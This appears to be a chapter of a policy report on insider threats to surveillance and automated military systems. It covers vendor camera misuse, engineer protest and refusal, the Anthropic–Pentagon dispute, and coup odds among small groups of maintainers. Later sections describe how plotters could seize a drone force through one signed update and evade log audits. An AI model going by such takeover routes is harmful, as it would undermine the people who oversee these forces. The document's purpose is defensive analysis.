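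British police forces look more closely at the person, through a system called non-police personnel vetting. Warwickshire Police runs a national scheme for contractors who work with several forces. Vetting staff search police intelligence as well as criminal records, so they can consider suspicions that never led to a conviction. The stricter levels add checks on finances and close family. But when the police inspectorate reviewed 725 vetting files on officers and staff in England and Wales in 2022, it questioned the decision in 131. Even if every check were done perfectly, vetting would probably still clear a salesperson who saw nothing wrong with showing customers a live camera.

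### Sales demonstrations in Dunwoody

Jason Hunyar, a resident of the Atlanta suburb of Dunwoody, used a public records request to get the city's Flock log for January 2025 to March 2026. The entries he published in *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* show that a Flock business development manager opened a pool camera at a Jewish community centre on 23 July 2025, and that a Flock vice president opened the camera in the centre's gymnastics room on 30 September.

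Flock confirmed that its staff had viewed cameras for sales demonstrations and said that Dunwoody had authorised this, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. Mayor Lynn Deutsch acknowledged that the city's old contract allowed demonstrations, but she was "concerned and perplexed" to learn about the community centre. On 13 April 2026 the council unanimously approved a new contract without the demonstration clause, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). Flock sent the centre a letter of apology.

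Thomas (2026) wrote in Flock's public reply, *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, that staff had viewed the gymnastics camera only once and that future demonstrations would use more public places, such as shopping car parks. The claim about a single viewing may be true, but the published log also shows Flock staff opening other cameras at the centre. Hunyar accuses the employees of spying on children, which Flock calls false. The log cannot show who is right because it records when someone opens a live camera, but not when they close it or why they were watching.

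Hunyar also reads the log as showing that Flock staff turned off multi-factor authentication (a second step at login) for some users and excluded some users' searches from audits. Hunyar (2026), in *Flock VP Watched Recordings From A Playground Camera 38 Times*, alleges that several Flock employees later disappeared from the city's user records. These changes may have innocent explanations, such as the removal of old accounts, but a vendor that can make them could also hide misuse.

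### Annotators in the Philippines

Flock also hired freelancers in the Philippines to label American footage for training its AI, according to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*. Reporters learned of this in late 2025 because the company had accidentally left training materials and a work-tracking page open on the internet.

Besides the privacy risk, whoever controls the annotators' labelling instructions could tamper with the AI, as could other staff who handle training data. Police customers may have no right to object to their footage being used for training. In *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, Gioino (2026) reports that the Los Angeles police inspector general found one agreement that let Flock keep data for five years and another that let it train AI on anonymised footage.

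### The sharing settings in Mountain View

Mountain View, California, had told Flock that it did not want to share plate data outside the state. From August to November 2024, federal agencies could still search the city's first camera through a nationwide setting. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that Flock turned the setting on without the police department's permission or knowledge. Flock kept no records for the period, so nobody can tell whether the searches returned any plate data.

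A statewide setting also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to searches by Californian agencies that the police chief had not approved. The department turned the setting off on 5 January 2026. By then, more than 250 agencies had run about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The city says its own audit found the problem, but Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) reports that the discovery followed the newspaper's request for records. The chief switched off all the cameras on 2 February, and three weeks later the council voted to end the contract.

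In an email to Californian agencies on 3 February, Flock Safety (2026) accepted that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities. It said it had disabled nationwide searches for Californian agencies in March 2025 and blocked new out-of-state sharing that June. It also maintained that every agency could always see its own settings. If so, Mountain View's police could have noticed sooner, but letting an agency see its settings is a much weaker control than requiring its approval to change them.

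### Police misuse and Flock's August measures

Most known misuse of Flock's system involves police officers. Gioino reports that The Washington Post found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, many to follow current or former partners. In August 2026 police in Florida arrested an officer accused of searching for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times in less than two years. According to *What to know about Flock Safety* (Silva, 2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, said that most stalking cases the firm had found came to light because a victim complained.

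On 13 August Flock announced new safeguards in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). By the end of the year, police customers would have to use software that flags abnormal searches. Officers would need a case code for each search except in emergencies, and Flock would automatically suspend suspicious accounts until an administrator reviewed them. The company also cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current periods.

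The Institute for Justice (2026) called the plan "window dressing", partly because understaffed departments would have to do the auditing. That seems too harsh, since an automatic lockout might have stopped the Florida officer long before the 700th search. Some departments have also acted on their own. The sheriff in Hall County, Georgia, said he would cut the number of people with access from 124 to 24. Atlanta reviewed 115,578 searches and flagged about 79 for further investigation.

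But the August announcement set no new limits on what Flock's own employees could view or change. Flock hired a security firm, Bishop Fox, to test its products, but such tests are mainly meant to find ways to break in, and the employees in Dunwoody already had access.

Flock laid off 391 people, nearly 28% of its staff, on 2 December (Sachs, 2026, *Flock announces layoffs, nearly 400 positions gone*). No report suggests that any of them misused their access, but the Opexus case gives Flock's customers good reason to check that no departed employee still has an account.

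### Verkada and Ring

Verkada, another camera company, had a similar problem earlier. Its customers included schools, hospitals, jails and police stations. In March 2021 hackers broke into its systems and said they could view about 150,000 cameras. They used a "super admin" account, which could open customers' cameras. Bloomberg reported that more than 100 employees had this level of access. Former employees said that staff had to enter a reason for viewing a camera, but nobody checked the reasons.

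In 2024 Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission case. The penalty was for breaking rules on marketing emails, but the settlement also required a security program with regular outside assessments.

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells doorbell and indoor cameras. The FTC alleged in 2023 that Ring had once let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, view any customer's video. In 2017 one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. A supervisor at first dismissed a colleague's report about it. Ring narrowed access in stages, and by February 2019 most staff needed the customer's consent to view a video. The company said it had fixed the problems long before the FTC investigated. Ring paid $5.8 million and agreed to delete some data, limit human review of videos and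 accept outside assessments for 20 years.

Both settlements came years after the events. Police departments need protection that works sooner, and the best time to demand it is before they sign a contract.

### A procedure for buyers

A department could require five things:

1. **Named accounts.** Each vendor employee with access has a personal account showing their job, and the vendor closes it the day they leave.
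2. **Access on request.** The department opens particular cameras or records to deal with a particular fault, and the access expires after a few hours. Any change to sharing settings needs written approval.
3. **Logs that the department holds.** The system immediately copies every view, search, download and settings change to storage that the vendor cannot edit. Entries include when each viewing ended.
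4. **Outside audit.** Every month, an auditor whom the vendor neither chooses nor pays compares the logs with the department's approvals. Small departments could share one.
5. **Penalties.** The vendor pays a fixed sum for each unauthorised viewing or change, and the department can leave the contract.

The Berkeley Police Accountability Board recommended several similar terms in March 2026. It found that Flock's proposed contract with the city let the company upgrade its platform without consent. The contract also limited Flock's liability to a year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per program, which might not deter a company worth billions of dollars.

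With good logs, past failures would have left these signs:

| Failure | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Sales demonstrations in Dunwoody | Sales staff open indoor cameras when the department has not reported a fault |
| Sharing in Mountain View | A vendor account changes a setting without approval, then unfamiliar agencies start searching |
| Annotators in the Philippines | Large transfers of footage to the vendor's training systems; later viewing may leave no trace in the department's logs |
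| Verkada's administrator account | One account opens many customers' cameras, a pattern visible only to someone who can compare their logs |
| Ring's employee | Repeated viewing of a few people's cameras without a request for help |
| Stalking by an officer | Repeated searches for one plate with no matching case, often outside working hours |
| Missing staff accounts | Names in the department's copy of the log are absent from the vendor's copy |

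Random checks work well against repeated misuse. If an auditor examines 1% of searches, the chance of missing all 700 of the Florida officer's alleged searches is about 0.09% (0.99⁷⁰⁰), although the auditor would still have to recognise one as suspicious. The same check would miss a single demonstration 99% of the time, but visits by vendor staff should be rare enough for the auditor to examine every one.

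These controls depend on the vendor's software reporting access accurately. In *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, an American Civil Liberties Union paper, Stanley and Yu (2026) point out that a company that writes the software can build in access that leaves no visible trace. They prefer end-to-end encryption, in which only the police hold the keys. The FBI's policy recommends against giving cloud companies the keys but allows it. End-to-end encryption would work well for body-camera recordings, which a department can decrypt and search on its own computers. It would be much less suitable for a shared plate-reader network, because the vendor could no longer search the data on behalf of thousands of agencies at once.

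### Tracking opponents and blinding the police

In a power struggle, a vendor employee with wide access could search for the cars of judges, legislators or journalists without involving any police officer. Even seven days of records could show where someone sleeps and works, which would be very useful to plotters who wanted to detain a few dozen people in one night.

The known misuse by vendor staff was for sales and personal curiosity, and no public evidence shows that an employee of Flock, Verkada or Ring tracked anyone's political opponents. Police have already run searches that come close to this. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's deputy searched nationwide for a woman suspected of having had an abortion, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has documented police searches connected with political demonstrations.

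An insider might also switch off cameras, delete records or suppress alerts for certain cars. Suppressed alerts would be the hardest to notice, because officers do not expect an alert for every car. There is even less evidence for this danger than for political tracking. The closest case is in Eugene, Oregon, where Flock reactivated a camera that the police had ordered it to shut down, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. This shows that the vendor could control a camera against the department's wishes, but not that anyone meant to harm the police.

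Police who lost their plate readers would work more slowly, but they would still have radios, patrol cars and witnesses. The risk grows when one company supplies several systems. In April Dunwoody also agreed to buy Flock's 911 software and drone service, so the same vendor could affect emergency calls as well as cameras. A city could reduce that risk by buying its emergency call system from a different company and practising regularly with the cameras switched off.

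## Engineers who refuse: protest and resignation as a check

Most insider controls treat maintainers as a danger, but maintainers can also be a safeguard, because anyone who wants to misuse an automated force may need their help.

Soldiers have stopped coups by refusing to help. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to prevent President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle urged the troops by radio to disobey the generals. Many conscripts did, and transport pilots flew their planes out of Algeria, which made it harder for the plotters to reach Paris. The coup collapsed within days.

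Refusal can also fail. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers took over, the army killed hundreds of people or more, and a military court sent Xu to prison for five years.

### What engineers may lawfully refuse

An engineer can refuse to build a system, refuse to maintain it, report wrongdoing or disable the system. US law treats these very differently.

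| Action | Example | Usual legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to build | An engineer declines to work on a weapon, or a company declines the contract | Lawful for civilians, though an employer can usually dismiss the engineer. The government can sometimes compel a company under the Defense Production Act. |
| Refusing to maintain | Engineers resign or stop preparing updates | Civilians can resign, but federal employees may not strike, and a company that stops early may breach its contract. Service members must obey lawful orders. |
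| Reporting wrongdoing | An engineer tells an inspector general about an unlawful change | Protected if the report goes to an approved recipient. Giving secrets to a journalist is generally a crime. |
| Disabling a system | An administrator grounds a fleet of drones | Usually sabotage or a computer crime, whatever the motive |

An administrator might ground drones to stop a coup, but a plotter might also ground them to help one, and colleagues may not know at the time which it is. A force therefore can't accept disabling a system as a form of protest. Refusing to sign a software update is much safer, because key custodians are supposed to decide whether to sign, and the machines keep running the previous version if they refuse.

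### Google: Maven and Nimbus

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to identify objects in drone video. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The protest changed Google's policy but did not stop Maven. Palantir took on much of the work, which grew into today's Maven Smart System. Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft also won related contracts. Google dropped its pledge against weapons in February 2025 and now supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks.

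Google was less accommodating to employees who protested against Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that it and Amazon won in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, according to the protest group No Tech for Apartheid. The company said they had disrupted colleagues' work, and it continued with the contract.

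The Guardian reported in 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their ordinary terms. If that is correct, Google's managers had given up much of their power to refuse before the sit-ins began.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and the company dismissed four employees.

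On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company's review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued.

Smith credited the reporting, not the protests. The protests probably added pressure, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the reporting. Unlike the Maven protest, this case ended with a customer losing services it was using, and Microsoft could point to a breach of its terms. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out soon after the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. If that is right, losing Microsoft as a supplier did little to reduce what the unit could do.

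### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the largest recent test of refusal, though it was the company that refused, so its engineers did not have to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the background in its August 2026 order. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

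In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

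Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War then told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also told program managers to design systems so that other companies could replace components without the main contractor's help, which makes it easier to remove a supplier that refuses.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and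 others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, whose memo had called the company hostile, emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Employees of other AI companies supported Anthropic. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about its dangers. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity in the Washington case.

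Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, given it no fair chance to respond, and misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban, though the administration was not entirely united on it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

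On 25 September the Washington court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Huamani notes that this case concerned a different rule from the California case, so both judgments can stand. The majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job and that he had stayed within his authority. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

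On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had made no public decision by late November. As of early December, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the law at issue in Washington.

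### The case for each side

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Congress, the courts and elected leaders already set limits on the armed forces, and on this view a company should not add its own. Michael raised a practical worry as well, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

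Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. The limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

The Pentagon can reasonably want suppliers whose terms it can accept, and Lin did not dispute its right to change supplier. Its case for the wider punishment is much weaker. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. If refusing a contract term can cost that much, other companies may not refuse even when they have better reasons than Anthropic did.

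"Any lawful use" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. Normally, government lawyers decide first and a court may correct them later. In a self-coup, the leader will probably claim the orders are lawful, and a court may rule too late. A supplier with a specific prohibition in its contract would at least have grounds to object without first winning a constitutional argument.

### When refusal works

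Refusal is most likely to work when the people refusing are hard to replace, act together and act in time. Anthropic was fairly easy to replace. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April generals and commanders were also calling smaller AI companies.

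The replacement still took about seven months. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was built into several systems. By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs Maven and has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because the old model kept working throughout the handover.

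Refusing to build the next version of a system has a serious weakness as a check on coups, because the current version keeps running and may be all that plotters need. It can't stop an order the same day, as soldiers' refusal can. During a coup, the engineers whose refusal matters most are those whose help the plotters need immediately, such as the custodians of cryptographic keys and the administrators who can give someone command of a system.

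Anthropic's supporters did not act together in any way that bound their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic while both companies supplied the Pentagon. A strike would have been a stronger test, but strikes can also fail. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. They were highly skilled and acted together, yet supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept a reduced service running.

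The number of possible replacements matters more than it might seem. Suppose plotters need three signatures to release an unlawful update, and each authorized signer decides independently whether to refuse.

| Chance that each person refuses | Chance of finding three willing signers among 5 people | Among 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 32% |
| 70% | 16% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.98% |

With 20 possible signers, plotters have about a one-in-three chance of success even if nine people in ten would refuse. With only five possible signers, they would almost certainly fail. In reality, people influence each other. One public refusal might encourage others to refuse, as de Gaulle's broadcast did, or a quick arrest might frighten them.

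AI agents make engineers who refuse easier to replace. As agents do more of the maintenance work, plotters need fewer willing engineers, and an agent will refuse only if its training leads it to. Ordinary precautions against a disloyal vendor, including the vendor clause in Trump's June memorandum, also make refusers easier to replace, because a force that can quickly replace a saboteur can do the same to a conscientious objector.

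### Should engineers have a veto?

The argument against relying on engineers goes beyond the Anthropic case. Nobody elected them, and they may refuse for poor reasons, such as dislike of the governing party. An engineer who withholds an urgent repair because they oppose a lawful war could get soldiers killed. Even a well-meaning engineer may know little about the operation they are judging.

Refusal can also help a coup. When right-wing troops marched on Berlin in March 1920 in the Kapp Putsch, senior army commanders refused to fight them, and the elected government fled. The putsch collapsed in less than a week because workers held a general strike, many civil servants ignored the new rulers' orders, and the central bank refused to give them money. An engineer who sympathised with plotters could help them as the commanders did, by refusing to restore the systems of loyal units.

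These are good reasons to deny engineers a general veto over policy, but weaker reasons to make them obey every order. Armies already distinguish between orders a soldier dislikes and orders that are plainly criminal. US military law, for example, presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, as an order to commit a crime would be. The same distinction could work for engineers, though many orders in a self-coup would fall between the two.

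### How vetting can remove the people who would refuse

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It had some reason to worry, since deterrence depends on crews who will launch, but it also lost an officer who had thought carefully about when to obey.

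Vetting for a military AI force could screen out engineers likely to refuse on a larger scale. The US adjudicative guideline on personal conduct lists unwillingness to follow rules as a concern. It does not require officials to reject people for lawful dissent, but a cautious official might see a dismissal for protesting as a warning sign. Companies also filter their own staff. Google and Microsoft dismissed some of their most determined protesters, and engineers who object to weapons are unlikely to apply to Anduril.

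As the table above shows, if screening for obedience cut the chance that each of five custodians would refuse from 90% to 50%, the plotters' chance of getting three signatures would rise from about 1% to 50%. The same screening might reduce leaks and strikes, so officials could easily think it had made the force safer.

A force can find engineers who are both reliable and willing to refuse by looking for people who follow rules even under pressure from a superior. Investigators could ask applicants for examples of times they raised a problem with a manager, and what they did when the manager disagreed. Someone who reported a missing safety check and then accepted an independent reviewer's decision would be a better choice than someone who never objected or someone who secretly sabotaged the system.

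### Protecting lawful refusal

US protections are strongest for reporting. Pentagon contractors may not punish employees for telling Congress, an inspector general or certain officials and managers about violations of law, abuse of authority or serious dangers to public safety. Separate rules cover intelligence work. Classified material must still go to someone cleared to receive it, so engineers need to know before an emergency whom to contact.

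An agency also may not punish federal civilian employees for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. The contractor law mainly covers disclosures, so an engineer at a vendor who refuses an unlawful task without first reporting it may have less protection. Congress could give contractors' employees the same right to refuse.

AI companies' engineers may fall outside both laws if they work on a general commercial model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of them when they report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer's protection can therefore still depend on who decides what is lawful.

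Protection from dismissal also does little for engineers who refuse if an agency can remove them by suspending their clearance. US law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, but courts seldom review the merits of clearance decisions. Engineers whose clearance is suspended after they refuse should therefore keep their pay, and someone outside their chain of command should review the suspension within days.

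A duty to refuse needs a narrow trigger. An Israeli military court gave the best-known description in 1958, after border police killed 49 Arab civilians at Kafr Qasim for breaking a curfew they did not know about. It said that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying over it. For maintainers, a force could write a short list in advance:

- changes that direct weapons against legislators, judges, election officials or peaceful crowds;
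- changes that transfer command to someone with no legal authority to hold it;
- orders to delete or switch off logs in order to hide what someone has done;
- releases that skip a legally required approval.

An engineer who received such an order would ask for it in writing, withhold their work or signature, leave the system as it was, and report the order to two bodies outside the chain of command. One of these bodies should be in the legislature, because a leader may control the inspector general. If an order was doubtful but not on the list, the engineer would report the concern and let an independent reviewer decide.

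The force must also stop commanders from replacing engineers the same night they refuse. It could impose a three-day wait before a new custodian's signing rights take effect, and notify the outside reviewer as soon as anyone requests a replacement. The wait would sometimes delay a legitimate repair, so the force would need trained deputies from several chains of command, while keeping the total number of signers small.

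Finally, it could run exercises that give custodians a set of realistic orders, most of them urgent and lawful but a few plainly illegal. Organisers would count how many unlawful orders the custodians signed and how many lawful ones they refused.

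## Whether a small engineering staff is easier to keep loyal than an officer corps

The US military has more than 200,000 active-duty officers. The hypothetical force has 200 engineers who can change its code and 20 people who can sign or release it. Some of these people might refuse an unlawful order, but a government also needs to know how likely they are to join a coup and whether such a small group is easier to keep loyal than an officer corps.

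### Why a small staff looks easier to control

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues argue that leaders survive by satisfying a "winning coalition", the people whose support they need. Soldiers and police have usually belonged to it. Heather Roff argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that autonomous weapons could shrink this group, because a dictator would not have to pay machines, promote them or worry about their opinions. Roff accepted that rulers still need institutions full of people, and pointed out that nobody has yet seen a system of repression that runs without them. Davidson and colleagues add that a ruler who took power in a coup could later replace even the allies who helped.

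A ruler would still depend on the engineers who maintain the machines, but there would be fewer of them than officers. Keeping so few people content is cheap. An extra $20,000 a year for each of 200,000 officers would cost $4 billion, while an extra $200,000 for each of the 20 people with signing or release rights would cost $4 million. Investigators could also spend weeks vetting each of the 20.

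A commenter on Roff's post saw further advantages in the case of people who remotely operate riot-control robots. These operators would work in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could guard them, and their work would leave digital records. Much of this also applies to maintainers. Engineers can discuss a coup over dinner without leaving a trace, just as colonels can, but changing the software will leave a record, provided that someone else keeps the logs. Engineers also command no troops who could come to their rescue if the police arrested them.

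### Whether a ruler can monitor and punish engineers

Peter Feaver, a political scientist, treats civilian control of the military as a problem of employment. Civilians give the armed forces a job but cannot see everything they do. Officers may "work", by doing what the civilians want, or "shirk", which includes working hard at something else. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's ideas suit African armies, explains that officers choose between the two according to whether they expect the government to notice shirking and punish it. Unlike many economists who study employment, Feaver does not assume that punishment follows automatically, because armies have weapons and governments have provoked coups by trying to discipline them. He calls a coup "the ultimate in shirking", since the military takes power from the civilians it is supposed to serve.

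Engineers seem easier to punish than officers because they cannot resist arrest by force, unless they have already taken command of the machines. But dismissal is a weak threat to someone who could find a better-paid job within a month. It also hurts the ruler, who may need months to find and train another person who understands the release system. And a badly handled dismissal can provoke the damage it was meant to prevent, as happened when Opexus fired the Akhter brothers before it had closed both their accounts.

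Noticing misconduct is harder still. *Agency Theory* compares a government taking military advice to a car owner listening to a mechanic, who knows far more about the car and profits from expensive repairs. A defence minister can find out where a tank brigade is, but few ministers can read flight software, so they must hire other engineers to check it and then decide whether to trust those engineers.

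Feaver suggests two kinds of monitoring that could help. "Police patrols" are inspections and audits that the government itself starts. "Fire alarms" are outsiders with their own reasons to expose wrongdoing, such as journalists or a rival military service. A second engineering team that wanted to take over the first team's work would be a good fire alarm, though it might exaggerate.

Close monitoring may drive good engineers away. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected that officers who felt new technology eroding their autonomy would bargain more with the president over resources. Engineers with other job offers can bargain more simply, by threatening to leave.

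Timing is another problem. Political officers, whom dictators place in army units to watch for disloyalty, are very good at detecting plots but poor at resisting coups already under way, according to *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (Matthews 2022). The same is probably true of people who read software logs. Their work can deter an engineer who expects to be caught before a coup, but one who expects the plotters to take power before the next audit has little reason to fear it.

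Feaver doubted that his theory would apply unchanged to countries where coups are a real danger, because it assumes that the armed forces accept the government's right to punish them. *Agency Theory* is more hopeful, arguing that governments and armed forces in such countries still weigh their chances, and that regional bodies such as the African Union can impose some penalties from outside. Neither argument offers much reassurance to a government that can punish its engineers only with a force they can switch off.

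### What changes when one update moves the whole force

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. (The count mentioned earlier found 457 over a longer period, so the two must define an attempt differently.) According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh considers coups coordination games, in which each person wants to end up on the same side as everyone else and so acts on a guess about what the others will do. He rejects the idea that they are battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins.

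Singh explains in an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) that an officer who hears that a coup has begun wants above all to avoid a civil war. The officer therefore tries to guess which side the other units will support, and joins it. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them.

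The reverse happened in Moscow in August 1991. The plotters had much more military power than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters had no support, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book. The plotters were almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off their attack on the parliament. Singh also found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, because generals have more influence over what everyone else believes.

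In an automated force, one update could remove most of this guessing about what others will do. Once drones that run the same software install a harmful update, they all follow the plotters' commands or all stop working. The plotters then need to persuade only the few people who must approve a release, instead of dozens of commanders. Those people may be quite junior, and they can act from an office hundreds of miles away, without a convoy that someone might notice.

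As long as some police officers and soldiers carried weapons, they would still have to guess which side was likely to win, and seeing many drones obey the plotters would convince them more than a radio announcement would. Loyal officials with their own signing keys might also send a second update to reverse the first. The coup could then depend on who kept control of the release system longest.

Orbach accepts the general idea of coordination but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups that Singh's book examines in detail took place in Ghana, and its data start in 1950. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. In Japan in February 1936, rebel officers seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In both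 cases, officers' guesses about who would win depended partly on whom they expected soldiers to see as legitimate. An engineer's colleagues may make similar judgements before they help with a plot or report it.

Orbach's third example is Turkey in 2016, where plotters seized a major television station, a step Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. It is hard to silence a country with many channels by seizing one studio, and it is similarly hard to capture a force with one update if its units run separate software under separate keys. Davidson and colleagues fear that militaries will not keep their software separate. If the same AI designs most of their systems in a hurry, those systems may share so much software that a few flaws could expose most of them.

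### The odds among 200 people and among 20

If each maintainer has a 0.5% chance of being disloyal at any given time, independently of the others, the chance that a group of n maintainers includes nobody disloyal is 0.995ⁿ.

| Size of group | At least one disloyal | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 people | 9.5% | 0.45% | 0.013% |

If any one of 200 people can release software, the force will probably include someone willing to misuse that power. If only 20 have release rights and two of them must agree, the chance that at least two are disloyal falls to less than one in 200. The force should therefore give fewer people release rights and require more of them to approve each release. It would still need two-person review, because the other 180 engineers could write a flaw that honest reviewers miss.

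A small group has a serious disadvantage when plotters try to recruit people who are not yet disloyal, because the plotters can approach fewer people who might report them. If each person approached has a 3% chance of reporting the plot, a plotter who must approach 50 officers stays hidden only about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰), while one who needs a single engineer stays hidden 97% of the time.

Some historical evidence supports this. In July 1980, several hundred Iranian servicemen and civilians planned to seize an air base and bomb Ayatollah Khomeini's house. The government arrested many of them before they could begin, and by several accounts a pilot they had recruited revealed the plan.

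Requiring three partners instead of one lowers the plotter's chance of keeping the approaches secret only from 97% to 91% (0.97³). For three engineers to be as hard to recruit in secret as 50 officers, each engineer would need about a 40% chance of reporting the approach. A force with few signers therefore has to make reporting much more likely, for example by giving signers someone outside their chain of command to call and by testing them with staged approaches.

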